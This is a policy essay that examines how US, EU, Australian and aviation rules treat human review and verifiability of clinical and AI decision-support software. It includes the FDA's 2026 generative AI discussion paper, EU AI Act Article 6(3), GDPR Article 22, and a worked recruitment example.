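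A time limit is also a crude measure of whether someone can check an output, because it ignores how long the checking takes. A clinician with a day's warning could probably spend ten minutes checking four inputs. The oncologist would need 15 hours to read her 60 papers, but her treatment plan isn't time-critical if it can wait a week.

The exempt software that ranks cancer drugs and another example, software that ranks treatments for depression, differ only in what the clinician can see. Both analyse a database of clinical studies with the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The depression software is a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or identify relevant warnings from the treatments' labels. If its maker added all of this, the software could leave device regulation without any change to its recommendations. If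 it ranked the wrong treatment first for one patient in ten before the change, it would still do so afterwards, and any gain in safety would depend on clinicians using the reports to notice the errors.

A large training set does not exempt software if the clinician lacks the information needed to review its output. The FDA describes software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It is a device because the clinician can't tell exactly which inputs it uses, whether the maker tested it on data separate from the training data, or which variables most influenced the result. By contrast, simple software that suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease can be exempt. It uses the patient's age and average daily steps, compares the patient with similar people, and shows how many days of step data are missing.

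Makers can't qualify through disclosure alone. Cooley reads the guidance as treating software that lacks verification and validation as a device. But a maker normally decides for itself whether its software is exempt, and the FDA doesn't examine the validation of exempt software before sale. For example, *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* says that NarxCare, which gives clinicians scores for patients' opioid risk, has avoided review before sale, although clinicians may be unable to review the basis for its proprietary scores. The paper also cites growing reports of patients who were refused pain treatment because of the scores. If that description is right, NarxCare benefits from the lightest tier without clearly meeting the condition meant to justify it.

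### Software for patients

The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients or caregivers. One of the FDA's examples is a calculator that helps a diabetic patient choose an insulin dose from planned meals, blood glucose and expected exercise. It doesn't qualify because its user isn't a professional and because the decision is urgent.

In effect, US law treats a professional licence as evidence that someone can check the advice. The FDA defines professionals as people licensed, registered or certified to provide health care, including pharmacists, dentists, technologists and clinical social workers as well as physicians. Relying on licences is much easier than testing every user, but it can overestimate some people's ability and underestimate others'. A patient who has managed diabetes for 30 years may spot an absurd insulin dose faster than a newly qualified dentist. The FDA partly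 corrects for this by asking the maker to specify which professionals should use the software.

Software for patients isn't always subject to full review, since the FDA has other policies under which it doesn't enforce its requirements for some lower-risk devices. The FDA can also clear such software for sale. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June the company UpDoc announced clearance for what it describes as the first software device with large language models that interact directly with patients. Clinicians deploy UpDoc's AI agents to carry out certain care tasks.

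General consumer services are more contentious. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people for care. They think the FDA should be obliged to intervene. According to KevinMD, the January guidance largely leaves out symptom checkers and health chatbots for consumers. The FDA took these up only in its August discussion paper.

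### Taking the exemption away

Under section 520(o)(3), the Secretary of Health and Human Services can withdraw the exemption from a particular software function after finding that its use "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The Secretary then publishes a proposed order, with the reasons and evidence, and allows at least 30 days for public comment before making the order final.

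In making that finding, the Secretary must consider four things: the likelihood and severity of harm if the software fails, how far the maker intends it to support clinical judgement, whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for its advice, and who will use it and where. Reviewability is a pass-or-fail condition in the exemption itself, but here it is one consideration to weigh against the severity of harm. The question is also more practical, because a maker may sincerely intend clinicians to review each recommendation, yet a clinician with four minutes per patient may have no reasonable opportunity to do so.

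The evidence is hard to get. Without monitoring reports from exempt makers, the FDA may have to rely on complaints, journalism or academic research. The FDA can also regulate software that meets the criteria for Class III, the highest-risk class of device, even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

Enforcement discretion is much easier to reverse. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that the FDA can withdraw it whenever it thinks that is necessary. Developers of single-recommendation software therefore have less legal security than developers whose products meet all four criteria, even though neither currently has to seek FDA review.

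### Do large language models qualify?

OpenEvidence is a prominent large language model product that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), a review by a university librarian and a library assistant, reports that clinicians can enter general questions or the details of a patient's case. The company promises answers with references, and its chief executive calls the product a search engine, not an "answer engine". Whatever its legal status, these features are close to those that favor exemption. But the company also says the tool helps doctors "make high-stakes decisions at the point of care", where they may have little time to open the references.

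Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), another law firm's alert, interprets the new enforcement discretion as covering some generative AI features, as long as clinicians can understand and verify the underlying logic and data inputs. But KevinMD calls the guidance "strikingly noncommittal" about generative AI, and says the FDA avoids the question of how a language model should meet the transparency requirements when its outputs are probabilistic.

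*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026), a paper on liability for mistaken diagnoses, argues that language models fail the review criterion if one takes it seriously. One reason it gives is that a model's answer is really based on a long series of probability calculations, which no clinician can usefully inspect. A clinician can ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation is another output and may not describe how the model reached that answer.

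This objection probably assumes a stricter standard than the FDA's. The agency accepts statistical modelling and machine learning as methods and asks only for a summary of the general approach. A clinician can also check a treatment recommendation against trials and guidelines without understanding the model, which fits Konrad and colleagues' argument for checking outputs.

The paper's point about citations is more damaging. A model may invent a source, or cite a real one that doesn't support its claim. A clinician can discover the second kind of error only by opening the source. If each source takes five minutes to check, an answer with 12 references takes an hour. An answer with references can therefore appear to satisfy the review criterion even though the clinician can't practically review it during an appointment.

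Keeping a language model within the exemption is also hard. In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (2025), Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested whether GPT-4 and Llama-3 would meet the FDA's criteria. They simulated a clinician who entered information about a case, asked for advice, and then asked again as the case developed. They also gave the models one or more examples of answers that would keep software out of the device category. Because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, they ran each combination of inputs five times and calculated the share of responses that met the criteria.

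Despite the examples, both models gave device-like advice across a broad range of clinical settings, Weissman told Penn LDI, and did so especially often in time-critical cases. In a case of likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. Both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which requires a trained clinician.

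The result does not make either chatbot a medical device, because legal status depends on intended use and most language models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions. The researchers judged the answers by the FDA's criteria from before the 2026 revision, so some of the single recommendations that counted as device-like might now fall under enforcement discretion. The emergency advice would not, because it still fails the review criterion. Both models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably. To prove this, a maker would need many more than five runs, because a model that gives device-like advice in one of every 20 runs on average would give none in five runs about 77% of the time.

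The study shows a problem with applying the exemption to a general chatbot. A conventional drug-interaction checker does one job, so its maker can specify the user, the inputs and the urgency in advance. A chatbot user's next question can change all three. A physician might ask about treatment options for high blood pressure, which the exemption could cover, and a minute later ask about a patient who has just collapsed.

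Weissman suggests several ways to deal with this. Developers could constrain a model's output to its approved use, though he notes that models are very hard to keep within a set task. The FDA could treat clinicians and bystanders differently, since they have different needs in an emergency. It could also create a new authorisation for "generalized" decision support that isn't tied to a particular disease or purpose. He thinks a new authorisation would probably be easier than confining a model to a single use, but doubts that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety and effectiveness across such a wide range of questions.

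## How would the FDA's 2026 ideas for generative AI treat users who cannot check?

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions, and invited comments until October 19 under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. The paper covers only software that counts as a medical device, so it excludes functions that qualify for the exemption for reviewable clinical software. Covington notes that the FDA leaves open which generative AI functions are devices.

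The paper isn't guidance or policy, and the FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. Formal policy could be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance years later. But the FDA's ideas can affect products before becoming guidance. Plans in which makers describe future changes to an AI device appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised such plans.

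### The two axes

The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis describes what the function does and how independently. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, lists four positions on this axis: non-directive information, information that directs action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. For example, a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event is non-directive, while a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs action.

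The other axis measures how severe the harm could be if someone relies on a wrong output. The examples below come from Crowell & Moring and from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by a consultancy that works for device makers.

| Function | Activity | Consequences of relying on a wrong output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Information | Low |
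| Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care | Information | High |
| Advising how to adjust long-acting insulin | Information | High |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Action | Lower than for stroke treatment |
| Starting orders for clot-dissolving stroke treatment | Action | Higher than for strep throat |

An output's place on the activity axis depends on more than its wording. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA thinks an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". The agency also notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive. That seems right, because the disclaimer identifies someone who could check the advice but doesn't ensure that the doctor sees it before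 the patient acts.

A chatbot can also shift from giving information to giving instructions during a conversation. It might start by listing a drug's side effects and end by telling the patient to stop taking the drug. Crowell & Moring report that the FDA is therefore looking at risk over realistic conversations instead of single answers.

### Where the user's ability to check comes in

The activity axis partly accounts for verifiability by separating supervised action from autonomous action, but verifiability has no axis of its own. Supervision makes an action safer only if the supervisor can recognise a bad order and has time to stop it. A clinician who approves 100 orders in ten minutes has six seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read it.

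The FDA is also considering the user's knowledge more directly. Innolitics reports that software for patients may move up the consequences axis because patients can't check its output.

Arnold & Porter report that the FDA considers its question about users' clinical knowledge consistent with the exemption's review criterion. But that criterion covers only the basis for a recommendation. The discussion paper is about whether the user can tell that an output is wrong, which is much closer to what matters for safety.

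The same concern applies to generalists who use tools for specialist work. A family doctor who asks an AI system about epilepsy drugs may miss a mistake that a neurologist would notice at once. But she may need the system more than the neurologist does, especially if the nearest neurologist has a six-month waiting list. If the FDA asked for more evidence whenever generalists were the intended users, some makers might sell only to specialists. The grid covers only risk, so the FDA would have to weigh the benefit to generalists separately when deciding whether to authorise a device.

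Crowell & Moring report that the FDA is considering placing laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing higher on the consequences axis, even though these functions are non-directive, because users often can't independently verify the basis for the results. For example, if software reports a high level of potassium in a patient's blood, a clinician can't tell from the number whether the patient is ill or the software has misread the signal. She could repeat the test, but the same software might make the same mistake. A treatment recommendation at least comes with reasons that she can compare with a guideline.

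This concern would also help justify excluding software that analyses such signals from the exemption for clinical software, but it wouldn't justify excluding software that analyses scans.

### Is an unnoticed error worse, or just more likely to cause harm?

It is a little odd to move a function up the consequences axis because its users can't check it. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which considers the probability and severity of harm. Software that acts more independently gets less human oversight, so its errors are more likely to cause harm. On this reading, the activity axis represents probability and the consequences axis represents severity. A user who can't recognise errors also provides little oversight, so the inability to check seems to belong with probability.

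The earlier formula for expected harm, $p\,(1-c\,d\,a)\,s$, leads to the same conclusion. Suppose users check every output in time, and clinicians catch 80% of errors while patients catch 10%. Then 20% of errors get past the clinicians and 90% get past the patients, so expected harm is 4.5 times as high for patients. The whole difference comes from the detection rate $d$, as the severity $s$ is the same for both groups. The FDA also defines consequences as the harm from *relying* on a wrong output, and a user who catches an error doesn't rely on it.

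One good argument for the FDA's placement is that errors nobody notices can continue. If an AI system recommends too much insulin, a clinician might realise the dose is wrong after one night of low blood sugar, while a patient who doesn't make the connection might take it for a week. Failing to notice the error therefore makes it more harmful, as well as more likely to cause harm. This argument applies to repeated decisions such as insulin doses, but much less to a clot-dissolving drug, which a patient receives once and nobody can take back.

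The choice of axis would matter in practice, partly because it could lead to double counting. An AI system that adjusts a patient's insulin at home might rank as fully autonomous because no clinician supervises it, and then move up the consequences axis because the patient can't check it. Both ratings would partly reflect the same missing check.

Another problem is that makers can improve detection rates but can do little about the severity of an overdose. Suppose a maker redesigns its software and shows in a trial that patients now catch 70% of errors instead of 10%. This evidence would clearly count in the maker's favor if the FDA treated inability to check as part of the probability of harm, but it would be less clear why a trial of users should change the rating if the FDA treated that inability as part of severity.

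Neither axis of the grid measures the software's error rate. A laboratory function that is wrong once in 10,000 readings is much safer than a similar one that is wrong once in 20, but both could fall at the same point on the grid. Leaving out the error rate makes sense if the FDA uses the grid to decide how much evidence to ask for, because it has to decide that before it knows the rate. If users can't catch a tool's errors, its maker should have to show that it makes few. This is a sounder way to use verifiability than the exemption's.

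The best solution is probably to give a separate rating for how well a stated group of users can recognise errors, and to revise that rating in light of evidence. Covington notes that the FDA is asking for feedback on whether its framework is useful, so this change is still possible.

### What would makers have to show?

Covington points out that the FDA hasn't yet explained how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III.

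As evidence, the agency might want makers to test the finished device on standard sets of cases and then confirm that it works in clinical conditions. Innolitics lists ten elements for the first stage, two of which bear on users who can't check. One treats false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure, and the other covers communication, including automation bias. A patient who can't judge a dose could still benefit from software that reliably flags its uncertain answers.

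For the second stage, the FDA describes five methods, most of which would reveal more about the device's errors than about whether users catch them:

- Retrospective evaluation runs the device on data from past patients, so nobody acts on its outputs.
- Shadow deployment runs it in a working clinic but hides its outputs from those providing care.
- Simulated consultations use trained actors as patients. They could show whether a clinician notices a planted error, but an actor is a poor substitute for a worried patient.
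- Clinician adjudication has experts judge real cases, and they may notice errors that ordinary users would miss.
- A prospective study follows the device in use, and could measure how often its actual users catch errors.

The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. That may be reasonable for many devices, but it means the FDA could rate a device as riskier because patients can't check it, or as safer because clinicians can, without anyone having measured how well either group checks it. A prospective study would also have to record who caught which errors, since counting only good and bad outcomes wouldn't show this.

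The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale tests only one version of a model on one population, that such studies can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells services to companies that would benefit, but its argument is serious for software that keeps changing. Lenz doubts that the agency will do this, because in her experience it has been reluctant to do so for other devices.

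The trade is more dangerous when users can't check. Suppose a device gives 5,000 outputs a week, 1% of them wrong, and its maker reviews its performance every four weeks. The device would make 200 errors before the first review. Clinicians who catch 80% of errors would miss 40 of them, while patients who catch 10% would miss 180. Patients also can't report errors they haven't noticed, so complaints would be a poor warning system.

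The FDA suggests having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, which would help catch errors that users miss. At a 1% error rate, a random sample of 300 outputs has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. But the review would come too late for a patient who had already received an incorrect output. The FDA should therefore be less willing to accept uncertainty before sale when it expects users to miss most errors.

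### The dispute over patients

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional body for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, supports the two axes in principle but urges the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier because its user is a patient. It distinguishes between a tool that gives a patient information to discuss at a future appointment and one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The Chamber thinks the consequences axis should reflect the whole path from output to clinical action, including the urgency of the decision and whether a qualified person reviews the output.

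The Chamber is right that these two tools are very different, and a rule that moved both up by the same amount would be crude. But the Chamber's proposal still depends on verifiability, with someone other than the patient doing the checking. It would give credit for that person's presence and qualifications, which don't show how many errors they catch.

The proposal works better for some errors than for others. If software wrongly sends a patient to hospital, the doctors there can discover the mistake. But if it wrongly classifies his chest pain as harmless, he may stay at home, and the doctor who could have corrected the advice never hears about it. Although the Chamber asks the FDA to consider both kinds of error, the second is a strong reason to treat some patient-facing software as riskier, even when the patient has a doctor's appointment next month.

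The Chamber also wants clear criteria and worked examples for placing devices on the grid, because otherwise makers and FDA reviewers may place similar devices differently. It opposes using the grid as a new classification system or as an automatic trigger for a specific kind of review. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design around them. A boundary based on verifiability would be especially easy to get around, because a maker could label a chatbot "for clinicians" to avoid a stricter rating for patient software, even if many patients used it.

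The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, since developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients also commented. An earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices after sale gives some idea of how these groups divide. Healthcare Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. Stronger reporting would matter most to people who can't recognise a wrong output, because they depend on someone else to find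 it.

A government spokesperson told the trade outlet MedTech Dive that the discussion paper would inform future guidance. In early November, Reuter's article still described a policy on generative AI as something the FDA "plans to develop".

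## Which other AI laws turn on human review of the output?

The FDA's discussion paper is unusual in that it addresses whether the user can recognise a wrong output. Most other laws that give weight to human review focus on how much an AI system's output influences a decision, or whether a person really makes that decision. A bank clerk can have full authority to approve a loan without being able to tell whether the applicant's credit score is correct, so a bank could satisfy a law about who decides even though nobody had checked the score.

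### The EU AI Act's filter

The AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, in eight areas that include education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Article 6(3) lets a maker take a system out of the high-risk tier, despite its listed use, if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

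- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment "without proper human review".
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of a narrow procedural task (sorting school applications by the grade applied for), an improvement to completed work (flagging contradictions in a finished decision) and preparatory work (finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim). The Commission published the guidelines for comment in May, and they aren't binding.

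Many of these outputs are easy to check, but they qualify for a different reason. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that scans visa files, puts the documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. It can leave the high-risk tier only if it doesn't rank documents, hide them or label any of them "useful" or "less useful". An official could probably check a "less useful" label in a minute by opening the document, but the label still counts against the tool because it affects what she reads. By contrast, the US exemption for clinical software can cover a ranking if a clinician can review the basis for it.

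The European Commission says that human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls within a listed use. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having a reviewer is a duty within that tier and doesn't exempt a system from it. The reviewer's role can help show that a task is, for example, merely procedural or preparatory, but a maker can't avoid the tier "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement. This seems right, because a maker can write such a requirement in one line of the instructions and has little control over whether anyone follows it.

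The draft is less clear about how much risk matters. It says that a system meeting one condition may leave the tier even if some risks remain, with no separate assessment of whether those risks are significant. But it also says that makers must read the conditions narrowly and in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome. Material influence is therefore the main test. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition* reproduces the Act's explanation that a system without material influence has no impact on the "substance, and thereby the outcome" of a decision. An accurate ranking can influence the outcome as much as an inaccurate one, so neither the tool's error rate nor how often users catch its errors affects whether it passes this test.

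### What counts as proper human review

Only the condition on patterns and deviations mentions human review. Suppose officials decide 1,000 benefit claims, and software then compares the decisions with earlier ones and flags 40 as inconsistent. The European Commission would allow officials to reopen those 40 only if they had finished the original assessments before the software compared them. The software also mustn't derive criteria from old cases and propose a new result. The review must be "meaningful and comprehensive", which means officials must consider the software's findings together with everything they considered the first time. To make that possible, the software should explain each discrepancy instead of just flagging it.

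This is the closest the AI Act's filter comes to a rule about verification. The official reaches her own view before she sees the software's output, so she has something to compare it with. If the software fails to flag a bad decision, the applicant is no worse off than without it. Neither protection applies when a tool ranks claims before anyone reads them.

But the draft describes how to conduct a proper review without specifying how often it should reach the right answer. An official could reread all 40 files, change 30 sound decisions because the software had flagged them, and still appear to have followed the procedure.

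### Profiling and self-assessment

A system with a listed use always stays in the high-risk tier if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it needn't involve a judgement or prediction about them. The European Commission describes a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. The tool could meet the condition on deviations, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

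This exclusion applies to most tools that score people, no matter how easy the scores are to check. Even if a lender published the formula for its credit score and let every applicant recalculate the result, the system would still be high-risk.

The maker decides whether its system qualifies. Before selling it, the maker must document the system's intended purpose, why it has a listed use, which condition it meets and why, and why it does no profiling. The documentation doesn't have to include evidence about how users behave. The maker must also register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a maker that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The US requires much less for exempt clinical software, whose makers don't have to register with the FDA.

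In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendment kept the four conditions and the profiling exclusion, but postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It also shortened the public register. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, makers of exempted systems still have to state which condition they rely on, but no longer have to list the countries where the system is available. They also no longer have to briefly summarize why the system isn't high-risk, a requirement in the original wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

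The amendment describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", which fits poorly with deleting the summary. A job applicant who suspects that a tool ranks people will be able to see that its maker calls it preparatory, but not the maker's reasons. The deletion saves the maker little work, since it still has to write the full assessment for the authorities.

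### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, regulates decisions rather than products. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

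Human review therefore matters at two stages. Article 22 doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the original decision, but if nobody does, the person affected may be able to ask for human review afterwards. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement at the first stage must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

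In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered how much a human must contribute to a decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case.

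The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't use her right to information about automated decisions against SCHUFA, and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling depends on what the lender does with a score, whereas the US clinical exemption and the AI Act's filter depend mainly on what the maker intends.

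Heavy reliance is hard to recognise from the results alone. Suppose a lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be accepting the scores without checking them, or they may be examining each file carefully and agreeing with a score that is usually right. To tell the difference, a regulator would need to know the detection rate, which is how often the staff catch wrong scores.

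### Human involvement in US rules

California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Businesses that use it for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must comply from January 1, 2027. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, the human decision-maker must:

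- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business that meets this test avoids duties such as telling people about the technology before using it and explaining its use on request. A human signature isn't enough, because the test covers the reviewer's knowledge, actions and power. But a reviewer can know how to interpret an output without knowing whether it is right. For example, a loan officer may understand that a score of 41 means a 41% chance of default but have no way of telling that the true figure is 15%.

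Colorado has moved towards regulating AI by its influence on decisions. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that were a substantial factor in much the same kinds of consequential decisions. Lawmakers postponed that law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences such a decision, so a business can't avoid it just by giving a person the final say. Human review comes after an adverse decision, if the person affected asks for it.

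The US government applies a similar idea to its own agencies. An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-25-21, classes AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must then test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

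The phrase "principal basis" in OMB's test resembles "rely primarily" in the US clinical exemption, but the test doesn't depend on whether anyone can review the basis for an output, so an agency can't pass it by adding references. The test's weakness is that the agency itself judges how much it relies on an output, and has an interest in calling the output one factor among many.

### Australia's clinical exemption

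Australia has exempted some clinical decision support software since 2021. To qualify, the software's sole purpose must be to provide or support recommendations to health professionals. It must not directly process or analyse medical images or signals from other devices, and its maker must not intend it to replace a professional's clinical judgement. These conditions closely resemble the US ones, but they don't require that the professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation.

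Australia demands less proof that clinicians can check the software, but its exemption keeps more protection in case they don't. Although the maker doesn't have to enter exempt software in the national register of therapeutic goods, the software remains a medical device. The maker must still notify the regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), meet basic principles of safety and performance, and report adverse events.

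| Rule | What the human must be able to do | What the human must do | Who decides that the test is met | Evidence asked for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Reassess the case, for tools that flag deviations | Properly review flagged cases before changing them; otherwise nothing specific | The maker, subject to national authorities | A documented self-assessment and registration |
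| GDPR, Article 22 | Change the decision | Take a real part in the decision | The organisation, then regulators and courts | No set form, but the organisation must be able to show that it complies |
| California | Interpret the output and change the decision | Analyse the output and other relevant information | The business, subject to the state regulator | No set test of reviewers' performance |
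| Colorado | Change an adverse decision | Reconsider it on request | The business, subject to the state attorney general | Records of compliance |
| OMB M-25-21 | Nothing that settles the class | Nothing that settles the class | The agency | Testing and an impact assessment if the AI is high-impact |
| Australia | Exercise clinical judgement | Make the clinical decision | The maker, subject to the TGA | Notification, and evidence of safety and performance |

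None of the six asks what share of wrong outputs the human catches.

### Checking an output and making a decision

A person can make a decision without being able to check the output behind it, like the clerk with the unexplained credit score. Conversely, an auditor might be able to recalculate every score and find every error but have no say in the decision, because the bank automatically refuses anyone who scores below 50. A refused applicant could still invoke Article 22.

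Article 22 of the GDPR protects interests besides accuracy, such as having someone listen to an unusual case and being able to argue with the result. A person may reasonably want these even if the system is right more often than the official who replaces it. Laws about who decides are therefore not defective for failing to measure error detection. But the GDPR and California's rules are poor precedents for giving a system lighter scrutiny because its outputs are checkable. Their reasons for making human involvement matter would mostly still apply if the human caught no errors.

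A test of influence can treat a tool as riskier because its output is easier to verify. When a tool gives clear recommendations and good evidence for them, users will probably rely on it more, which makes it more influential. A maker who wants to leave the AI Act's high-risk tier does better to remove the recommendations than to improve the evidence. The main advantage of a test of influence is that it's easier to enforce than a test of verifiability. An authority can see from a product's design that it ranks people, but would have to run an experiment to learn how many bad rankings users notice.

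### One recruiter, three laws

Suppose an employer receives 300 applications for a job. An AI tool summarises each in 100 words, and a recruiter reads the summaries and picks 20 applicants to consider further. Reading the summaries takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds each, while reading all the applications would take 25 hours at five minutes each.

Under the AI Act, the result depends on what the summaries contain, because recruitment is a listed use. The European Commission's draft guidelines would exempt a tool that organises information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search, but not one that ranks candidates, even if recruiters can override the ranking. They also treat a tool as high-risk if its "competence profiles" affect who reaches the shortlist.

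The summarising tool falls between these examples. If it fills in the same fields for everyone, such as degrees, employers and dates, its maker has a good argument that the work is preparatory. If it picks out each applicant's strengths for the job, it is assessing suitability, and probably profiling too. How carefully the recruiter reads the applications afterwards makes no difference. The maker also can't avoid the problem by splitting the tool into one module that extracts facts and another that scores them, because the Commission would assess the combination as a single system.

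The employer might use a general chatbot instead. The European Commission says that if a maker presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them only in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. If the maker properly excludes recruitment but the employer adapts the chatbot for it anyway, the employer may take on the maker's duties.

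Under the GDPR, the question is instead whether the 280 rejections are solely automated. They probably aren't if the recruiter reads each summary and forms her own view. The SCHUFA ruling was about a probability score, so a court would have to extend it to cover a plain summary. The case against the employer becomes much stronger if the tool adds the words "weak match" and the recruiter rejects almost everyone with that label. Whether the rejections are solely automated could therefore depend on how she uses the software.

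If California's privacy law covers the employer, the recruiter must be able to interpret the summaries, have the authority to reject people, and analyse any other relevant information. She easily meets the first two requirements, but an applicant's full application is surely relevant information. If she rejects 280 people from their summaries alone, the employer may well fail the test and owe those applicants the duties that apply to automated decisions. If she reads every application in full, the employer has a much better case, but the tool has saved her no time.

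If the recruiter checks the summaries by opening only the 20 applications she likes best, she will find any that made those applicants look better than they were, but she will miss errors that led her to reject someone. Suppose the tool left a required professional licence out of 2% of the summaries, which is six applicants. She would reject all six as unqualified without opening their applications. Reading 60 of the 280 rejected applications at random would take her another five hours and uncover only one or two of the six on average. A tool that fills in fixed fields can make this mistake as easily as one that writes prose, yet the case for removing it from the AI Act's high-risk tier is stronger.

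## How do aviation and car safety rules credit the checking of a tool's output?

An aircraft maker can use a software tool without first proving it reliable, as long as engineers check everything the tool produces. Aviation standards have worked roughly this way since at least 1992, and carmakers follow a similar rule. Like the US exemption for clinical software, these rules are less strict about a tool when people can catch its errors. But they give credit only if the checks actually happen.

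Before a company can rely on a tool's output unchecked, it needs evidence that engineers call tool qualification. In aviation, the requirements come from DO-178C, which covers the software that runs on the aircraft, and DO-330, which covers the tools engineers use to build and test that software. Neither standard is compulsory. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes them as one acceptable way to show compliance, but a company that chooses this way must follow it in full.

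### When an aviation tool needs qualification

DO-178C is largely a list of objectives, such as showing that the source code does what the design requires. According to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an unofficial paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, which supports users of the standards, a company must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. An error in a compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, could ruin a whole program. Yet companies don't usually qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program anyway.

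The verification has to be independent of the tool. If the tool's job is to find errors, someone has to check how it searched as well as read its warnings. The US clinical exemption has no equivalent requirement for a drug alert that should have appeared but didn't.

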